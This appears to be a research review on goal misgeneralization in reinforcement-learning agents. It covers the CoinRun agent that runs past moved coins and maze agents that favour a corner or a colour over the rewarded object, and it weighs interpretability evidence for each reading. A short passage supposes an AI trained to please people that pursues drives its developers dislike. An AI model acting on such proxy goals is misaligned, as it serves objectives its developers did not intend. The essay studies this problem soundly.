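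If the agent reliably collected more coins when they were visible than when they were invisible, that would be evidence that it detects coins in some form and is not completely indifferent to them. Finding no clear difference would be less informative, because it would fit either blindness or indifference. To settle whether the small gap in the work of Langosco and colleagues is real, researchers could run the same agent on the same levels with the coin visible and invisible, and report coins collected, deaths and arrivals at the wall separately.

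All three comparisons also measure outcomes, not actions. An agent might hesitate near a coin, or jump towards some coins and away from others, and still end with the same total. A more sensitive test would erase the coin from single images and compare the actor's action probabilities with and without it. This could reveal an influence too small or inconsistent to affect the score. If erasing the coin changed nothing, we still couldn't tell whether the agent was indifferent to the coin or blind to it, because the equations above describe that case.

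### Memory and the scrolling view

Another possible defence of the agent is that it wants the coin but forgets about it. Cobbe and colleagues describe the image that a CoinRun agent receives as centred on its character, and the documentation of *Procgen Benchmark* lists this as the default for the version that Langosco and colleagues modified. As the character runs right, a coin enters the image at the right edge, moves across it and disappears on the left.

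The original agent has no memory, so once a missed coin is out of view, it must behave as it would if the level had never had a coin. Even if it valued only coins, it could not deliberately go back for one. Its failure to return from the end of the level is therefore evidence about its goal only when the coin is still in view, as in the picture from Armstrong and colleagues.

Lack of memory does cause mistakes in this game. The agent that Hilton and colleagues studied failed about one level in 200 on the ordinary game, and they often traced the failure to missing memory. In one case, a passing enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent jumped too far and hit it. In another, the platform it was trying to land on had dropped below the edge of the picture.

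Shah and colleagues replicated the result with a network that included an LSTM (long short-term memory), a component that carries information from one time step to the next. Their agent could in principle have kept track of a coin after it left the screen, but it still went to the end of the level and typically ignored the coin. The failure therefore does not depend on using a network without memory.

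Their network also removes a subtler handicap, the lack of information about velocity. According to Cobbe and colleagues, an agent has to know its own velocity to play optimally, and can get it from the painted squares, a stack of recent frames or a recurrent network. The original agent had no frame stack or recurrent network, and the Procgen version leaves out the squares unless a researcher switches them on, so the agent may have misjudged some jumps at coins. The agent with the LSTM could work out its velocity from successive images, but it still missed the coins.

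However, an agent that can store memories has not necessarily learned to use them. When every coin is at the right-hand end, training never rewards an agent for remembering a coin it has passed or for turning back. Agents can learn this skill with other training. Cobbe and colleagues built a harder game, CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters several coins across a larger level so that the player sometimes has to retrace its steps. Their agents, which had an LSTM, were close to optimal after about six billion time steps and explored the levels reliably. The agent of Shah and colleagues had a memory but no such training, so it may have been unable to go back for a coin even if it detected the coin on the way past.

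But turning back only matters after the agent has missed a coin. The character starts at the left end with nearly every moved coin ahead of it, and most coins will come into view before the character reaches them. Some will sit on a high platform or behind an obstacle, and the agent will lose sight of them during the detour needed to reach them. To reach a coin on open ground a few steps ahead, the agent only has to respond to something in the current image, without using memory or changing direction.

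## CoinRun: what the network detects and values

An agent that detects the coin and one that doesn't can follow the same path, so researchers have also looked inside the network. The earliest work examined an agent that had played only the ordinary game, where the coin is always at the end of the level.

### A coin feature in an ordinary agent

For *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues trained an agent for about two billion time steps. They focused on the third of its network's five convolutional layers, where it was easiest to tell what the network was detecting. They wanted to know which objects this layer detects and how each one affects the critic's estimate. Only the coin earns a reward, so that estimate is in effect the probability that the agent will finish the level, discounted slightly for each time step it still needs.

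Their method, attribution, divides the critic's estimate among the activations in the layer. Write *a* for the activations that an image produces and *F*(*a*) for the estimate that the rest of the network computes from them. The attribution is then

*a* ⊙ ∫ ∇*F*(α*a*) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

The gradient ∇*F* gives the estimate's sensitivity to each activation. The integral averages that sensitivity as the activations grow from zero to their actual values, and ⊙ multiplies each activation by its average sensitivity. The results add up to *F*(*a*) − *F*(0), so a positive number means an activation raised the estimate by that much.

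The layer has 32 channels, too many to inspect one by one at every position in the image. Hilton and colleagues therefore used non-negative matrix factorization to look for a few combinations of channels that account for most of the attribution. To label a combination, they collected the image patches that activated it most strongly. One combination responded to coins, and others responded to buzzsaws and to moving enemies. Attribution was usually positive for coins and negative for enemies.

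So a CoinRun network can develop a feature for coins. Training doesn't determine how much that feature would matter elsewhere in a level, because coins and long walls both appear at the end of every training level. Hilton and colleagues give a toy example in which the estimate ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall. All three give the same estimate in training, but for a coin in the middle of a level the estimate would rise by 1, 3 or 0 points, respectively.

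The detector itself may depend on the coin's surroundings. The critic's estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for one time step because the network falsely detected a coin in a curved yellow-brown background shape that happened to be next to a wall. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the network identifies objects from small configurations of pixels, and that such shortcuts behave unpredictably on unfamiliar images.

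The coin's position on the screen also matters. The image is centred on the agent, which approaches the coin from the left, so coins never appeared in the left half during ordinary play. A moved coin ahead of the agent appears on the familiar side, though in unfamiliar surroundings. Once the agent has passed it, the coin appears on the left, where the network has had no practice at detecting coins. This weakens the example from Armstrong and colleagues in which an agent jumps at the end wall with a coin in view behind it, since that coin was in the left half of the image.

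Hilton and colleagues confirmed some of their features by editing the network. They changed the weights of the next layer so that it no longer received the combination of channels for buzzsaws. Deaths from buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while other failures hardly changed. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised the deaths they caused from 0.16% to 4.69%. The edits show that these features influence what the agent does. They made no such edit for the coin, so the evidence about the coin feature concerns only the critic's estimate.

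They also proposed a diversity hypothesis, which they call highly unproven. It says that a network develops interpretable features for the things that vary in its training, because without that variation, training doesn't favor features that generalize. If the hypothesis is right, we shouldn't expect ordinary training, where the coin is always in the same place, to produce a coin feature that works independently of the end of the level.

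### The same tools on altered levels

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the first version of the 2022 paper, Koch, Langosco and colleagues considered it natural to say that the CoinRun agent had a robust capability and a non-robust objective. The positive value that Hilton and colleagues had found for the coin did not fit this account easily. In a post accompanying the 2021 paper, jbkjr and Langosco asked whether the critic still valued a moved coin while the actor ignored it, or whether both ignored it.

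They ran the tools from *Understanding RL Vision* on levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. When they searched for features again on these levels, they did not find the single coin feature. Several features had coins among their strongest examples, but mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none appeared to detect the coin independently of its context. The published agent also ran past moved coins, so its coin feature was evidently not enough to make it pursue them.

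jbkjr and Langosco called these results somewhat inconclusive. The network seemed sensitive to the coin in some way, but they couldn't say how. They thought another analysis was clearer, in which they followed the critic's estimate through one complete run on an altered level. The estimate may have reacted to the coin, and it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall. This was a single run, and a commenter asked whether they had tried others.

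The feature search, taken at face value, supports the capability reading, because a detector that works only in familiar surroundings will miss a moved coin. Jacob Hilton gave several reasons for caution in a reply under the post.

The altered levels came from a different version of the game, which lacked the velocity squares that the agent had trained with. This difference may matter more for the coin feature than for most. According to *Understanding RL Vision*, that feature also responds strongly to the horizontal velocity square when the agent is running right at full speed. Part of its usual input was therefore missing on the altered levels, whether or not the coin had moved. Hilton pointed out that trained weights were available for both versions, so researchers could separate the effect of removing the squares from the effect of moving the coin.

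Hilton also objected to how jbkjr and Langosco had chosen the features. The factorization picks out combinations that account for a lot of attribution, and they had run it on the altered levels. If the coin affected the critic less there, the factorization could miss the old coin feature even if it still existed. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their attribution on altered ones.

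The images used to label features can mislead as well, because they show only the most extreme examples. Coins may fill the images for a feature that gives them only a small weight. Hilton thought something similar had happened in the original study with a feature labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". All of its example images contained buzzsaws, but the network often used it for platforms without buzzsaws. So the coins in the new images do not establish that those features are mainly about coins.

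### Two causes of lower attribution

Hilton's most important point for this dispute was that attribution could be lower because the coin feature is less active (a change at the "bottom" of the network) or because the critic gives the feature less weight (a change at the "top").

Attribution multiplies an activation by the value estimate's average sensitivity to it, so attribution alone cannot show which of the two has changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coin beside the end wall produces an activation of 10 and that each unit adds 0.3 percentage points to the estimate, giving an attribution of 3 points. If a moved coin has an attribution of only 0.3 points, the activation may have fallen to 1, which would mean that the network barely detects the coin, as the capability reading holds. Alternatively, the sensitivity may have fallen to 0.03, which would mean that the network detects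 the coin but gives it little value. That is closer to the goal reading.

Measuring the activation and the sensitivity separately would be simple, and Hilton recommended checking, but the result might still be open to dispute because recognition could continue past the third layer. That layer could respond to a yellow disc anywhere, and a later layer could combine the disc with the wall into something like "coin at the end of the level". A moved coin would then activate the early feature but have no effect in later layers. One researcher might say the network detects the coin but doesn't value it, and another might say it fails to recognize a coin away from the wall. All of this also concerns the critic, while the actor chooses the actions that take the agent past the coin.

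### The critic's estimate with and without a coin

In the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues tested the critic of their own agent more directly. They compared its average value estimate on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They concluded that the critic assigns high value to the proxy instead of the intended objective.

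The higher estimate at the end is expected, because the reward always arrives there in training, but the coin's lack of effect is more informative. The critic discounts future reward by a factor of 0.999 per time step, so a reward 200 steps away is worth about 82% of an immediate one. If a coin appears a few steps ahead of an agent that is 200 steps from the end, a critic that valued coins wherever they were should raise its estimate from about 82% to nearly 100%, assuming that the agent survives and takes the coin. An effect that large would probably show up in 950 images, though a rise of one or two points might not.

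The test has the same limit as the comparison between visible and invisible coins in play, since a flat estimate is consistent with a network that doesn't detect the coin and with one that detects it but doesn't value it. Because the critic and the actor share a convolutional network, a reaction to moved coins would have shown that information about the coin passed through the shared layers, where the actor could have used it too. The critic did not react, so we learn little about what those layers contain.

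Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the critic's estimate, using the plain gradient of the estimate with respect to each pixel. In both ordinary and altered levels, the maps showed large attribution to the end wall and only occasionally to the coin, enemies and buzzsaws.

They were careful about what the maps could show. The sign of the attribution was often hard to interpret (buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate), so they relied only on its size. They scaled each map by its own largest value, which allows comparisons within an image but not between images. A gradient also describes the effect of changing a pixel slightly, which can differ a lot from the effect of removing the whole object. They concluded that the end wall appears more important than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

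The occasional attribution to the coin makes it less likely that the network fails to detect the coin at all, at least for some images. This can be consistent with the flat average over the 950 images, since the coin's influence could be small, or could raise the estimate in some scenes and lower it in others.

### A wall that the agent can pass through

To test whether the critic and the actor had made the same mistake, as the results so far suggest, Langosco and colleagues replaced the solid end wall with a permeable one. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked with the agent just left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. An actor that followed this estimate would stay at the wall, or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through.

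They describe the critic's proxy as "move to the wall" and the actor's as "move right", so the actor had learned "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The result also fits a hypothesis in the 2021 version that a policy of going as far right as possible is favoured because it is simple in terms of actions.

The agent didn't stop in any of the 114 cases, so the true rate of stopping is very probably below 3%. But training levels ended at the coin, so the actor never had a reason to learn to stop. An actor that used the wall as its target might also press right on arrival and go straight through. The test is therefore evidence against an agent that deliberately stays where it expects the coin, but it doesn't rule out that the wall influenced the route.

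The difference between the actor and the critic complicates talk of "the agent's goal". The usual summary, "reach the end of the level", describes the critic better than the actor. Since the actor chooses the behaviour, the agent's behavioural objective is closer to "move right". The critic's estimate is a forecast of the reward the actor will collect, not a desire, and in training the critic could forecast well from the wall alone.

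For this reason, evidence that the critic values something is poor evidence that the agent is trying to get it. The agent from *Understanding RL Vision* had a critic that rated coins positively and an actor that ran past coins that had been moved. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could misgeneralize in this way even if the critic had learned the true value function. A critic that gives the coin no value also does not show that the actor lacks the information to find it. To decide between the readings, we need to know what information the shared layers contain and how the actor uses it.

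### Looking for the coin near the output

Trinh and colleagues came closer to testing this while teaching an agent to ask for help. They trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun and a second, the expert, on levels where the coin had been moved. They then trained helpers that decided at each time step which of the two should act. One helper received the raw image, and another received features from the penultimate layer of the ordinary agent's network.

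The helper with the raw image called on the expert in 11.4% of time steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper with the agent's features did so in 6.1% of time steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and it seemed to call on the expert near ledges, regardless of where the coin was. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's features do not capture the coin's existence. They had also fitted an anomaly detector to the same features and found that its requests for help did not correlate with a coin appearing in the middle of a level.

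This is the strongest direct evidence for the capability reading of CoinRun, but it has gaps. The researchers trained the helper to earn reward, not to report coins. Many coins in its training levels lay on ledges, and asking for help at ledges worked so well that it outscored even the expert playing alone. The helper may have left coin information unused because it could score well without it.

The choice of layer is a bigger problem. A network doesn't need to carry information to its penultimate layer if that information doesn't affect the output. So even if the goal reading is right, and the agent detects coins in its early layers but gives them no weight, the penultimate features might contain no information about coins. Trinh and colleagues did not test the earlier layers, where Hilton and colleagues had found a coin feature in their own agent.

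Trinh and colleagues let the ordinary agent ask for help whenever its action probabilities were unusually uncertain. It asked most often at the far right wall and rarely when it met a coin in the middle, which fits either reading. They suggest that the agent may have realized at the wall that there was no coin. The simpler explanation is that the agent is unfamiliar with standing at the end of a level without the level finishing.

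### What a probe for coins could show

Other researchers have applied similar tools to CoinRun agents without testing moved coins. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, reports that an agent jumped onto buzzsaws much more often after its internal signal for a buzzsaw was replaced by the one for a harmless box, but gives no statistics. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compared attention maps for five agents trained on only ten levels. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler components, on a related agent with several targets. Nobody appears to have published a decisive test of whether the standard CoinRun agent's shared layers detect a moved coin and whether the actor would respond to that signal.

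Researchers can test whether a network detects the coin by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the frozen network's activations. If the probe can tell images with a moved coin from otherwise identical images without one, the activations contain information about the coin. The result can vary greatly with the layer. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) trained probes to detect cheese at one position in a maze, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without any. On a measure that combines missed cheese and false alarms, the probes scored between 99.88% and 100% on the outputs of the main convolutional blocks, 81.20% at the layer that produces the actor's output, and 2.73% at the layer that produces the critic's. A researcher who probed only the critic's output would have concluded that this network had no information about the cheese.

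A probe's success in an early layer can be equally misleading. The maze probe scored 99.88% after the first convolution, which does little more than filter the image. The coin is in the image, so some trace of it will almost certainly survive the first few layers whatever the agent has learned.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that the problem is general, because a linear probe can also recover facts about the input from a sufficiently large network with random weights. In their simulation, a probe did nearly as well on an untrained network with about 100 units as on a trained one. They also show that a probe can miss a feature that is there if the network packs too many features into the same units. They conclude that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a linear representation.

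Their tests on image models suggest running the same probe on an untrained copy of the CoinRun agent's network as a control. A standard probe on a pretrained image model accounted for 88% of the variation in the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. On an untrained copy, it accounted for 41% for the people and only 17% for the animals, which were smaller. A coin is also small, so the gap between a trained and an untrained agent could be informative.

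They also recommend testing whether a probe transfers to new conditions. In CoinRun, researchers could train a probe on coins beside the end wall and test it on coins elsewhere. The training images would have to include end walls without coins, or the probe might learn to detect the wall. If this probe worked at the wall but failed elsewhere, and a second probe trained on moved coins succeeded, the network would contain the information in a form that depends on context, which is roughly what jbkjr and Langosco suspected. Kutluozen and colleagues propose other measures based on a feature's share of the network's overall activity, but these would be less useful here because a small object can account for very little activity and still be clearly represented.

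Even a good probe result would not show that the actor can use the information. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), probes could read the state of a grid world from a language model's activations, but changing the activations in a single layer did not easily steer the model. By contrast, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained probes for planning-related concepts on an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, then changed what the agent did by adding the probes' directions to its activations.

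The same intervention on CoinRun could help decide between the two readings. Researchers would take the network's signal for a coin beside the end wall and insert it at a spot in the middle of a level. If the agent went to that spot, it would be able and inclined to pursue coins it detected, and it would be missing real moved coins because it failed to detect them, as the capability reading holds. If the agent ran past the spot, and a probe showed that real moved coins already produced a clear signal of the same kind, the goal reading would have much stronger support. If it ran past and real moved coins produced no such signal, the agent would have both a detection fault and a wrong goal, and better detection alone would not make it collect the coin.

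## Cheese in the corner: an agent that sees the object and often passes it by

Researchers have tried an intervention much like this one on a maze-solving agent, shown on screen as a mouse. The agent comes from the second demonstration by Langosco and colleagues, who took the idea from a proposal by Evan Hubinger. In the ordinary Procgen maze game, the cheese lies at a random spot, and the mouse earns a reward of 10 for reaching it, which ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues instead trained the mouse with the cheese fixed in the upper right corner. When they then moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

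The maze avoids some of the complications of CoinRun. Each image shows the whole maze, so the cheese never scrolls out of view, and the mouse needs no memory to go back for it. The mazes also have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. When the cheese lies on a side branch, the mouse has to leave the route to the corner to get it, and a mouse that ignored cheese would seldom do that by accident.

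### Widening the training region

Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a square region in the upper right, and varied the side of that region from 1 to 16. The full grid is 25 by 25, including walls, so the largest region covers about two fifths of it. When the side is greater than 1, the corner is no longer a perfect proxy for the cheese, because a mouse that waits in the corner square will often miss it.

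The mouse did better on fully random mazes as the region where the cheese could appear in training grew, but it kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising. A possible explanation is that heading for the upper right remains useful in nearly every training maze, and only the last few steps depend on where the cheese is. Training on a small region therefore rewards a mixture of heading for the corner and going to the cheese, without forcing the mouse to choose between them.

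*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* adds a qualification from a rebuilt version of the maze with the special corner at the top left. Some training levels had the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, and the rest had it exactly in the corner. With standard training, the agents did badly on fully random mazes whatever the size of the region. A wide region probably helps only if enough training levels use it.

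These rebuilt agents also help with the dispute about perception, because their input is a symbolic grid that includes the cheese's position. A blurry image therefore can't explain why they pass the cheese. They still reached the corner reliably when the cheese was elsewhere. But their networks might have learned to ignore the part of the input that marks the cheese, so a narrower version of the capability reading remains possible.

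### When the mouse goes to the cheese

The most detailed study of a corner-maze agent is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023). They had 15 networks from Langosco and colleagues, one for each region size from 1 to 15, and concentrated on the size-5 network, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers.

Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and kept those with a decision square, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. They also discarded mazes with the cheese inside the 5 by 5 training region. In the remaining 5,239 runs, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so it doesn't simply ignore cheese. In some of the other runs it reached neither the cheese nor the corner, so it went to the corner in less than 28.6% of runs.

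To find out what influences the choice, they fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability *p* that the mouse reaches the cheese:

log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃

Here *x*₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square, *x*₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and *x*₃ is the straight-line distance between those two. All three coefficients were negative, so the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger. Mini and colleagues chose these three from 11 measurements because the signs of their coefficients stayed the same over 2,000 random splits of the data. They warn against reading much into the sizes of the coefficients.

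| Information used for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict that the mouse reaches the cheese) | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| Without the distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance to the cheese | 81.7% |

Using the three distances to predict the agent's choice removes more than a third of the errors made by always predicting the same outcome. Most of the improvement comes from how close the cheese is to the corner. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is a surprising predictor, because walls make it irrelevant to how long the trip takes, and an efficient planner would consider only the number of steps. Mini and colleagues suggest that cheese close by on the screen triggers the agent's pursuit of it. But they are more cautious about this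 variable than about the number of steps, and leaving it out lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point.

They also ran the regression on the networks for sizes 3 to 15, with about 550 mazes each. In all 13 networks, the mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was further from the corner. Even training on a 15 by 15 region did not remove the influence of location.

In a comment, co-author Monte MacDiarmid (username monte m) described how success varied with the cheese's offset from the corner. The size-5 mouse was perfect inside its training region. Outside it, success was clearly related to the offset, but not linearly. MacDiarmid added that this was not direct evidence of causation, because only large mazes can have cheese far from the corner, so some of the apparent effect of distance could be an effect of maze size.

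These statistics fit both readings. On the goal reading, the cheese and the corner are competing goals, and the cheese has less influence the further away it is. On the capability reading, the network may be worse at detecting cheese that is further from where it appeared in training.

### Channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the image has become 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels by eye and found 11 that tracked the cheese. When they put the cheese in different places in the same maze, the active spot in channel 55 moved with it.

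The network's design makes this less surprising. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so a filter that learns to detect cheese in the upper right will tend to respond to cheese elsewhere too.

A channel can track an object without affecting behaviour, so Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of the 11 channels with activations from a different maze. If the channels affect behaviour by carrying the cheese's location, the swap should change little when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes and more when it is not. Over 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese locations matched and in 40% when they differed.

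A finer measurement gave a weaker result. Averaged over all open squares in 30 mazes, the action probabilities changed by 0.88% when the cheese locations matched and by 1.26% when the second maze was chosen at random. For 11 other random channels, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%, with no sign of an effect of cheese location. The cheese-tracking channels evidently carry something besides the cheese's location, since the 0.88% figure should otherwise have been close to zero.

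Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal. A more modest interpretation is that the channels encode where the cheese is and later layers determine how the mouse responds. Even this interpretation counts against the capability reading.

### Redirecting the mouse

Mini and colleagues ran the maze counterpart of inserting a coin signal into the middle of a CoinRun level. They changed only one of the 32,768 activations at that stage of the network, setting channel 55 to +5.5 at the point corresponding to a chosen square. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

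It did not go everywhere they aimed it. To measure how well the edit worked, they removed the cheese and calculated a score for the direct path from the start to each target square:

score = [π(*a*₀ | *s*₀) × … × π(*a*ₜ₋₁ | *s*ₜ₋₁)]^(1/*t*)

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the mouse makes each of the *t* correct moves. The mean makes long and short paths comparable, but it is not the chance of reaching the target. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. On a ten-step path, those scores would give the mouse about a 1.3% and 2.6% chance, respectively, of walking straight to the target. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find.

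The edit raised the score at every distance from the route to the corner, but targets far from that route remained harder to reach. Copying in activations from mazes with the cheese in the bottom right had the same result, and the mouse usually went to the upper right anyway.

The artificial signal had the same strength at every location. If remote cheese failed to attract the mouse only because the channels responded to it weakly, a strong signal at the same spot should have attracted it. The difficulty seems to arise later, where the network turns a location into a movement.

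That does not fully rule out a capability explanation. The later layers trained on signals from the upper right of the maze, so the network may have the location of cheese in the bottom right but never have learned to use it to find a route. But the mouse reaches cheese outside the training region in most mazes, so any such inability would have to be partial and get worse with distance.

### Making the mouse ignore the cheese

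Mini and colleagues also found a way to make the mouse ignore cheese that it would otherwise have taken. They recorded the activations at the start of a maze with the cheese present, recorded them again with the cheese removed, and took the difference, which they call the cheese vector:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector from the network's activations as the mouse moved made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square.

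Mini and colleagues conclude that subtracting the vector probably removes the mouse's ability to see cheese at one location. In two of the mazes they illustrate, the mouse then behaved as it did when they took the cheese away, though in a third it did not. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. If subtracting the vector had weakened the mouse's interest in cheese, the subtraction should have worked wherever the cheese was.

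The resulting agent is roughly the one that the capability reading describes. It can't detect the cheese, but it moves through the maze competently and heads for the upper right. An observer who saw only its path would probably say that it had the wrong goal.

Adding the cheese vector had no effect on the probability of turning towards the cheese. If the unedited mouse passed the cheese because the cheese signal was too weak, strengthening that signal should have made it turn towards the cheese more often. This result counts somewhat against the capability reading. However, later layers may not respond to increases in the signal beyond a certain strength, and in many mazes the mouse was already likely to choose the cheese.

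Mini and colleagues also computed a vector for the corner. They altered a maze so that the mouse could get further into the top right, and again took the difference in activations between the two versions. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, so the network seems to handle the two influences at least partly separately.

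### Networks that never had to find the cheese

It is hard to argue that the size-5 network's mouse passes the cheese because it can't detect it. But this network had a reason to learn to detect cheese. In training, the cheese could be on any open square of a 5 by 5 region, so it had up to 25 possible positions relative to the corner. A mouse that couldn't tell them apart would have wasted time or missed the reward.

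The network for size 1 had no such reason to learn a filter for cheese, because its cheese was always in the corner and it could earn full reward by recognizing the corner. It might have learned one anyway, since the cheese is a conspicuous object in that corner. Mini and colleagues left the networks for sizes 1 and 2 out of their regressions because these did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 region. As with the CoinRun agent, this behaviour could mean either that the networks did not detect the cheese or that they detected it but did not pursue it.

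This limits what the study can show about the original demonstration, which used the fixed corner, and it limits the conclusions for CoinRun even more. The size-1 mouse is the closer comparison, since the CoinRun agent also trained with its object in one fixed setting, and any coin feature it learned may depend on the end wall. The size-5 result shows that an agent can fail in the typical way while its network tracks the object it was rewarded for, but not that the other agents fail for the same reason.

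Nobody appears to have published a search for cheese-tracking channels in the size-1 network, which is the obvious next test. Later studies of maze agents have tended to train new networks. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, for instance, studied an agent with a modified design, trained on ordinary mazes where the cheese can be anywhere. The largest component of the paper's probe for cheese at one position accounted for only 30% of the variance, and it took 16 components to reach 90%. This agrees with the finding that the size-5 network tracks cheese in several channels at once, but the agent trained on ordinary mazes had even more need to detect cheese than the size-5 agent did.

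### One goal or several drives

Mini and colleagues conclude that their network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. Dorn, Alex and Krueger reach a similar conclusion in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, using a simple environment where they could specify some goals to the agent explicitly but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals. They propose that subtle features of the environment select the goal, much as an instruction would, and call this implicit goal conditioning. But they report that the choice was often inexplicable. The maze study could predict its agent's choice better, using its three distances, but these predictions were still wrong in more than one maze in six.

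Some researchers have objected to the term "misgeneralization" because it covers two different faults. Suppose a developer trains an AI to make people happy. The AI might pursue a single concept that resembles happiness in training but differs from it in unusual cases. Or it might have several drives, none aimed at anything like happiness, whose combined effect happened to please people during training. These researchers argue that in the second case the AI has no concept of happiness that could generalize badly. The usual comparison is with evolution. Humans who use contraception were never pursuing genetic fitness, so they have not misunderstood it.

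Others reply that the term fits the second case better than the first. If the AI makes people happy in ways its developers dislike, it still does well on the training objective, so the objective is at fault. On this view, goal misgeneralization requires the system to do badly by the standard it was trained on.

The size-5 mouse is closer to the balance of drives. Its network tracks the cheese separately from the corner, and the mouse usually goes to the cheese, so it has not confused the two. During training, the pull towards the upper right and the pull towards nearby cheese led to the same place, but in the test they often lead to different places. But unlike the human who never had a concept of genetic fitness, the mouse represents the object it was rewarded for.

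"Wrong goal" is therefore an awkward description of this mouse. Shah and colleagues require the agent's behaviour to be consistent with some goal other than the intended one. Reaching the corner can't be that goal, since the mouse fails to get there in most of the mazes that force a choice. A goal such as "take the cheese if it is near enough, and otherwise go to the corner" only redescribes what the mouse does.

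A more principled account treats the mouse as wanting both the cheese and the corner and weighing each against the length of the trip. A more distant corner should then attract the mouse less. But no measure of the distance from the decision square to the corner, used alone, predicted the outcome better than always guessing "cheese". These measures might help in combination with other variables, but the simplest version of this account doesn't fit the data well.

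Having several drives doesn't make an agent erratic. Brown and Young tested whether the choices of 108 maze agents followed a consistent ranking. They gave each object a score and assumed that an agent picks object A over object B with probability

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B)).

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs of objects and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, even though the agents never had to choose between objects during training. An agent can thus respond to several features and still have stable preferences, which is a reasonable basis for saying that it has several goals.

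Brown and Young's results also suggest that further training towards the right object may not remove such a drive. When they trained agents to seek one object and then a second, the agents continued to value features of the first, including those the second lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

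## Yellow line or yellow gem: a preference traced to colour channels

The cheese experiment made the mouse choose between an object and a place. In their next demonstration, Langosco and colleagues put the yellow line at a random spot in each training maze so that location would not affect the choice. In the test, the mouse chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of the 102 runs they counted.

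In the 2021 version of the experiment, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, it always went to the star, so it also favoured colour over shape.

jbkjr and Langosco put the result down to the agent's inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a network and its training algorithm towards one of several solutions that fit the training equally well. That leaves open why the bias should favour colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for the cause by training over 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million episodes.

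### Objects that disappear from the image

Ramanauskas and Şimşek started with the original code and found that objects often disappeared from the images. In a maze of 25 by 25 squares, shrinking the picture to 64 by 64 pixels leaves each square only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished in about half and the gem in about a fifth. Objects that remained visible took up only one to four coloured pixels. They therefore consider the original result relatively weak, since the agent could not have seen the red line about half of the time.

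A rough calculation suggests that vanishing lines explain only part of the 89%. Suppose the two objects vanish independently, and an agent with no preference takes the visible object when it can see only one, and otherwise picks at random. Only the gem would be visible in 40% of mazes, only the line in 10%, both in 40% and neither in 10%. This agent would take the gem 40 + 20 + 5 = 65% of the time. An agent that always chose the gem when it could see both would take it 85% of the time, much closer to the published figure. So the original mouse probably favoured the gem, but the raw percentage overstates how strongly.

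The yellow line must often have vanished during training as well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent may have learned a search routine, such as following the left wall, for mazes where it could not see its target. The original objects also differed in unintended ways. The gem and the training line were slightly different yellows, and the red line had a few yellow pixels.

### A smaller maze

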